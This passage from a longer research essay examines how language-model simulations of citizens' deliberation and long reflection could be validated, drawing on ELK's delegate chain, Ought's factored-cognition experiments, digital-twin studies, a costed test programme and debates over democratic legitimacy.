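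Researchers could also test simulators over gradually longer horizons and watch whether the error levels off. In the table, the errors for k = 0.9 and k = 1 are 4 points apart after 50 rounds, which a large study could detect. This would be much better evidence than repeating ten-round tests. But after the same 50 rounds, the errors for k = 0.99 and k = 1 are only about 1 point apart, although the first eventually levels off at 10 points and the second never stops growing. A test of any length could miss a problem that develops more slowly. Researchers have followed the same people for decades in some studies of health and ageing, but a test that long would finish too late for most of the decisions it was meant to guide.

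### Building long reflection from short steps

A more ambitious idea is to check a long process of reflection one short step at a time, rather than extrapolate from a few days of agreement. If people could check every step, perhaps nobody would need to check the whole process.

The idea comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good instead of a list of good things. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a procedure precisely. A simulated person would deliberate in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, and the AI would adopt the values the person eventually settled on. Christiano thought this goal would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. One weakness is that the person might reach bad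 conclusions because their situation would be so unlike anything real people experience.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, proposes a chain of delegates instead of a single leap. You consider how the next 24 hours might go and choose which possible future version of yourself should make decisions for you. You might prefer the version who had dinner to the one who went hungry. You could also choose someone else you consider wiser. Your delegate then chooses the next one in the same way. After very many steps, the final delegate may understand questions that you can't, and the AI picks the action it predicts this delegate would like best.

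Nobody in the chain has to judge anything more than a day away. But the report acknowledges that small errors at each step could send the process "off the rails". It describes this risk as unavoidable, because ordinary life is also a chain in which each day's choices shape the person who makes the next day's.

That is a fair defence of letting people reflect gradually, but the chain still has to be extremely reliable. A century contains about 36,500 daily steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent damage that nobody noticed, the chance of avoiding such damage for the whole century would be less than 3%. At 1 in a million, it would be about 96%. To establish a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need to check about 3 million steps and find no failures. The chain could tolerate more mistakes if later delegates could notice and repair them, as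 in the earlier case where k is below 1.

Some damage would not be visible on any single day. In one of the report's examples, somebody watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant manipulator and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. The proposed remedy is to compare many possible versions of this person, who each saw different advertisements. Nearly all of them would reject making paperclips, so the one who wants to would stand out.

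However, the report also describes a case in which this remedy gives the wrong answer. Suppose people can think clearly only in a particular atmosphere and slowly go mad in any other. Most versions of a person, each placed in a different atmosphere, would then go mad, and the sane one would be the exception. Similarly, if most of the prompts or models used to simulate deliberators shared a bias, the unusual run might be the one to trust.

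The proposal also gives less support to simulation than it might seem to. The AI mainly has to keep people safe and preserve their options while they work out for themselves what they want. It does not have to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think. A developer who runs a simulator for a thousand simulated years, however, wants the answer before anyone has done the reflecting.

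Experiments by Ought, a nonprofit research lab, give some idea of how well people can check a long argument in pieces. Ought (2018) called its approach factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small tasks for people who don't know the larger question. In one experiment (Ought 2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made true and false claims about them. They supported each claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument. A claim passed if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

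Judges who saw a claim without a supporting argument did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the cut-off for a valid step after seeing the results, and accuracy was 55% to 67% under three other settings. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

The method's mistakes are especially relevant to long reflection, because each step can look reasonable even when all of them leave out something important. Under one of the looser settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. In one case, quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The rest of the review made clear that the characters were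 older, but no short quotation showed this.

Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for long arguments to succeed, even if they are sound. The arguments had about four steps each, so if mistakes on different steps are independent, accepting 10 of 24 true claims means judges passed a sound step about 81% of the time. Even if they passed 99% of sound steps, an argument with 100 of them would pass only 37% of the time. Computers can check mathematical proofs with thousands of steps because they almost never misjudge a step, and because a proof is valid whenever all its steps are. Judges of moral and political arguments make mistakes more often, and those arguments can fail even when each step is valid.

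Better judges, including AI systems, might do much better than the 2020 participants. Ought expected accuracy to improve as arguments gained more levels. Accuracy was 65% with one level and 69% with two, but these results could not establish whether even the second level had helped. Before trusting a chain of thousands of steps, a developer would need to test whether accuracy holds up as the chain gets longer, using questions whose final answers somebody can check.

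## What would a credible validation programme require?

Existing comparisons have limitations that let anyone who dislikes their results dismiss them. The Shin-Kori simulation covered a single question whose outcome was already in the models' training data, and DEBATE covered hundreds of groups but only half an hour of discussion in each. A credible programme would address such objections before it began.

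Few studies of simulated people come close to that. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective assessments, for example whether the simulation looked believable to the researchers, hired raters or another language model. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that, at a minimum, the check should concern the outcome the simulation is meant to inform, use data from people, and give similar results over repeated runs.

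### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A team that defines success after seeing its results can nearly always find a measure on which the simulation succeeds. If the simulation gets the majority wrong, it may still get the direction of change right, and if it gets both wrong, its transcripts may still score well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore recommends deciding what evidence will be required before validation begins.

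How much evidence is enough depends on the use. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. If a party wants to learn how voters form their views by talking to each other, they require a human group whatever the stakes. If it only wants to compare draft messages, the standard rises with the cost of a mistake:

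| Stakes | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | Personas invented by prompting a model |
| Medium | Reversible choices, such as drafting answers to common questions | Agents built on data about real voters, corrected with some human feedback |
| High | Paid advertising and the targeting of voters | The same human correction, plus tests on real people before the party uses any message |

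These rules rest on judgement rather than measured error rates. The ban on simulating how views form reflects faults in current agents, such as agreeing too readily, so a simulator that passed a demanding test might deserve an exception. But the principle that tolerable error depends on how a forecast is used applies equally to deliberation. A city choosing which of five topics to give a citizens' assembly can tolerate a 10-point error that would be too large for a developer who plans to change a chatbot's answers about abortion without consulting anybody.

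### Sealing the simulation before the forum meets

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that a test measures a model's real predictive ability only if the test material does not overlap with its training data. They advise researchers to use models with fixed, published weights and to test them on documents published after the weights were released. A forum that has not yet met is ideal for this, because nobody has written about its result.

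Researchers can also fool themselves by adjusting prompts until the simulation matches the forum's results. Novelli and colleagues describe a related danger, "results shopping", in which a party commissions simulations until one gives the answer it wants. The team should therefore deposit its prompts, program, predictions, number of runs and rule for combining the runs with an outsider before the forum meets.

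Studies that compare language models with human research subjects rarely test the models on new scenarios. A review of 53 such studies, cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), found only one that did.

Even a sealed simulation can draw on published research on deliberation in general. A model trained on findings that deliberative polls reduce partisan hostility may generate friendlier agents for that reason. This does not harm a forecast, but it makes a match between the simulation and the real forum weaker evidence that agents respond to arguments as people do.

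The programme also needs to prevent a team from picking topics on which its simulator does well. Hullman and colleagues describe a remedy from another study, which is to define the full set of relevant scenarios and test a random sample. For forums, the simulator's intended user could list 200 topics and pick some at random. The error measured on those topics could then be used to estimate the error across the whole list, with a known margin of uncertainty, but not for topics outside it.

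### Giving agents the same forum as people

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested personas on America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Dallas. They built 526 personas from 13 demographic facts about each participant and asked them the poll's questions before and after giving them balanced briefing material. Among the real participants, hostile beliefs about the other party's supporters fell by 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Among the personas, they rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1, fell by between 1.0 and 1.4 points with three other models, and barely moved with DeepSeek V3.

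The people had also spent a weekend talking with members of the other party, while the personas in this test had only read. The missing conversations may therefore explain some of the mismatch. A programme should give agents the full briefing and the same group size and discussion rules as the people had. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a failure comes from the simulator or the procedure.

A simulation sealed before the forum can't include the experts' answers to participants' questions, because experts give those answers only once the forum has begun. One solution is to seal the program instead of its output. After the forum, an outsider would run the sealed program with a transcript of the expert sessions, but without the small-group discussions or the final survey. The model would need to be an unchanged copy with no internet access.

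As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both models they tested, more than three times the drop among people after a weekend of deliberation. Merely adding text to the prompt had evidently moved the answers, so tests of simulated deliberators need a placebo briefing as a control.

### Simple rivals

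A simulation with hundreds of agents might be no more accurate than a much simpler method. A programme should include at least three rivals, each with the same access to the participants' first survey:

- **No change.** This forecast did better than all six simulations of the Shin-Kori poll.
- **A direct forecast.** Researchers give the same model the survey and the briefing and ask what share of participants will support the proposal afterwards. If this works as well as the simulation, the agents are an expensive way of getting the model's guess.
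- **A sealed monologue.** If agents that never see each other's turns predict the forum equally well, the simulated discussion adds nothing to the forecast.

The programme also needs parallel real forums on the same topic, to estimate the noise ceiling.

### Would richer personas help?

Most simulated deliberators are given only a few facts about the person they represent. To give agents more information, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each in 2024 and gave each agent one person's transcript. The agents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they answered again two weeks later.

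That is impressive, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the data are not public, so it is hard to tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. For example, someone who tells an interviewer about their church has already answered several questions about religion.

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people who had earlier answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They gave those answers to a model to create a "digital twin" of each person, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table is 100% minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a percentage of the scale. The correlation shows whether people with higher answers also had twins with higher answers.

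| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (answers drawn at random, without a model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but a model with no information about the person reached 73%. The extra answers helped to rank people but hardly brought the twins' answers closer to people's own. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they estimated the group's average about as accurately as a survey of ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results. Correlations were lower than usual on political questions.

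Peng and colleagues report much lower correlations than Park and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured different things. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with their agent's across many questions, and a model can score well on that measure by predicting agreement with statements that nearly everybody supports. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people on the same question, which is the relevant test for predicting who in a forum will change their mind.

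*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) suggests that the missing detail includes stable individual differences between members of the same party. Simulated American publics were more polarised than real ones and too uniform within each party. Adding random noise to the answers did not fix this, but adding stable individual differences helped.

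None of these studies involved deliberation, and a more accurate first opinion may not make an agent respond to arguments more realistically. Organisers can supply first opinions without interviews, by surveying the real participants and giving each agent the answers of the person it simulates. The programme should then compare agents that have only these answers with agents that also have that person's interview. Two hours of interviewing per participant is worthwhile only if it reduces the error in predicted opinion change.

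### Repeating a result is not confirming it

A simulation that gives the same answer every time can look trustworthy. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested this in *Consistently Wrong*, which the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break summarised in November 2026. They surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and created 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

The simplest method, which generated many respondents from a single prompt, had an average pass rate of 0.59 on the consistency checks between waves. A more elaborate method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, raised the rate to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for real samples. But agreement between simulated and real answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every condition, so the elaborate method had mostly made the simulation's errors more consistent.

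Researchers still need to repeat their runs, because a single run may be a fluke. But as Larooij and Törnberg argue, repeating runs only tests whether the model behaves consistently, not whether the simulation resembles people.

### Changing the forum and predicting the difference

Ordinary forums resemble each other, so a simulator might predict their results well without capturing what makes people change their minds. Organisers can test this by changing one feature at a time, such as removing a section on costs from the briefing, seating like-minded people together, or adding another day. They would randomly assign participants to the original or the changed version, and the simulator would have to predict the difference between the results.

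A difference is harder to predict correctly by accident, because agents that drift towards the model's default opinion will tend to predict no difference.

Before the first meeting, the team should also seal predictions for a weekend, a month and perhaps a year ahead, to see whether errors grow as the predictions reach further into the future.

The programme should also include models from several developers. The five models Wali and Tayyab tested failed in quite different ways, so one model's success may reflect a default opinion that happens to be close to the public's. Success with models from several developers would be more convincing, although they all learn from much of the same text. A pass should apply only to the version tested, because an update could change how the agents behave.

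### A worked example

Suppose a user draws 16 topics by lottery from a list of 200. For each topic, organisers recruit 400 people and split them at random between two weekend forums, each with 20 groups of ten. Participants answer ten policy questions before and after their forum. Another 200 people per topic answer the same questions both times without attending a forum.

On eight topics, the two forums follow the same procedure with different experts and moderators, to measure how much real forums vary. One of the two also reconvenes after a month of further study, while members of the other only answer the survey again. On the remaining eight topics, organisers change the briefing, composition or length of one forum.

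Leike estimated that a mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) compares the cost per participant to that of a small conference. The table assumes $300,000 for each forum of 200 people, or $1,500 per person. The other unit costs are also rough assumptions.

| Item | Number | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend forums | 32 | $300,000 | $9.6 million |
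| Second meetings after a month | 8 | $300,000 | $2.4 million |
| People who only answer surveys | 3,200 | $50 | $0.2 million |
| Staff, transcript coding and independent scoring | | | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | | | **$13.7 million** |

Almost all the money would go on people, because simulating all 32 weekends once would cost only hundreds of dollars at Leike's 2023 estimate of tens of simulated hours per dollar.

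If 15% of a forum's 200 participants switch towards a proposal and 5% switch away, the measured change has a standard error of about 3.7 points after the earlier correction for discussion groups. Even a perfect simulator would therefore miss each measured change by about 3 points on average. In the first three Texas polls, opinion moved by about 8 points on the average index. With changes of that size, a perfect simulator would beat the no-change forecast by about 5 points. If opinion moved as little as it did among panel members with a view on Shin-Kori, no simulator could beat that forecast by much.

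The number of topics largely determines how small an advantage the programme could detect. Suppose a simulator's advantage over its best rival varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over 16 topics, the standard error of the average advantage is:

3 ÷ √16 = 0.75 points

The programme would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of about 2.2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Extra questions on the same topics would add little information, because a simulator that gets one question wrong will often get related ones wrong too. If those errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten questions provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 3.0.

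The tests on eight topics are less sensitive. Under similar assumptions, the programme could reliably detect the effect of a changed briefing only if the change moved opinion by nearly 4 points on average in the predicted direction. The simulator's average error would have to grow by about 3.5 points during the extra month before anyone could be confident that it had grown.

The pass marks for a forecasting tool might be:

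- a smaller average error than every rival, with a 95% confidence interval for the advantage that excludes zero
- the right direction on at least 80% of the questions where both parallel forums clearly moved the same way
- an average error for each large demographic group no more than 5 points above the overall error
- a positive correlation between predicted and real differences when organisers change the forum

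The condition on demographic groups matters because errors can cancel out overall and still distort comparisons between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an analysis based on its labels was biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The more teams enter, the more likely it is that one wins by luck. If 20 teams enter simulators that are no better than the best rival, and each has a 2.5% chance of beating it by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Organisers should limit each team to one main entry and test any winner again on new topics.

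Preliminary checks that don't require a large human survey could eliminate weak simulators. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) use such checks to test whether simulated opinions are logically consistent and match what people who know the subject expect. None of the nine models they tried passed in full. These checks can show that a simulator is bad, but passing them is not evidence of accuracy, because the expectations may themselves be wrong.

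A smaller programme, with one forum on each of six topics, would cost about $1.8 million before staff and surveys. It could reliably detect only advantages of about 4.3 points or more, so it would identify an excellent simulator but miss many useful ones. The cheapest way to start would be to deposit sealed predictions for forums that governments already plan to hold. Those topics would not be a random sample, and few would have a parallel forum, but each new forum would add a clean test at little cost.

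### What would a pass license?

Users could apply a simulator that passed the forecasting test to similar forums on topics from the same list, as long as they published its typical error with each forecast. The forecasts could help planners decide, for example, where a real forum is most likely to change opinion. Passing the test would not make any single forecast safe to act on, since a simulator with an average error of 4 points can still occasionally be off by 15.

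A developer with thousands of questions could get more from the simulator by continuing to consult people on a few of them. Hullman and colleagues call this approach statistical calibration. In its simplest form:

corrected average = simulated average on all questions + average of (real − simulated) on the questions put to people

Suppose simulated forums on 1,000 questions show an average of 62% support for a cautious answer from a chatbot. Real forums consider a random 50 of the questions, and the simulated figures are 4 points too high on average, so the corrected average is 58%. If the simulator's errors vary between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correction has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Ludwig and colleagues therefore argue that simulated subjects can amplify a small human sample but not fully replace it. The method corrects only the average, so the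 estimate for any particular question could still be 10 points off.

To test whether a simulator can surface arguments, the team would seal a list of simulated arguments before a forum meets, and coders would later check it for gaps. A simulator that did well could contribute to briefing materials, with people from the relevant groups checking how it represents them. Organisers would still need to ask participants what the list had missed. Novelli and colleagues report that simulated focus groups were very repetitive and soon stopped producing new ideas, and they doubt that simulations can discover what matters to people. But a list with only a few arguments nobody had considered may still be worth reading.

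For idealized reflection, passing a validation test would show only that the simulator follows people's changing views over a month of study. That is a reason to take its further conclusions seriously as suggestions, but it would not justify acting on them. Calibration can't help, because it requires a sample of people who have already done the idealized reflection.

### Does accuracy give a simulation authority?

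If the forecasts became almost perfect, a government might ask why it should keep paying for forums. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and not just for the decisions they produce. They say language models should not replace the fair and transparent procedures that reconcile competing interests among people who have unequal power and disagree deeply. Their survey covers models used as stand-ins for individual citizens, including the digital representatives that Jarrett and colleagues trained.

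If pollsters could predict every election result exactly, most people would still object to cancelling the vote, because a prediction doesn't give anybody the chance to decide. Syed and colleagues add that a process with binding results must be open to checking. They compare a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct to a vote count that is accurate but impossible to audit. A validation programme doesn't answer this objection, because all its tests concern accuracy.

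The natural reply is that the simulation only advises. Leike wanted people involved in every important decision, and an adviser has to be useful but doesn't have to be elected. Lazar and Manuali themselves think that language models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account. A published simulation that people can read, criticise and ignore seems to fit in that sphere.

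However, advice can gain power that nobody intended it to have. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about politicians who learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it back to the public. Real opinion might move towards the simulated version, which would also make the simulator look more accurate than it was. Novelli and colleagues foresee that campaign staff under time pressure will choose a simulation that takes hours over a focus group that takes weeks, and that after a few elections they may no longer know how to run a good focus group.

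The reply therefore works only if people keep deliberating and can overrule the simulation. One safeguard would be to send a random share of questions to real forums every year, however confident the simulator's users are, and withhold the simulated results until participants have voted. These forums would also supply the human sample needed for calibration and show whether the simulator was getting worse.
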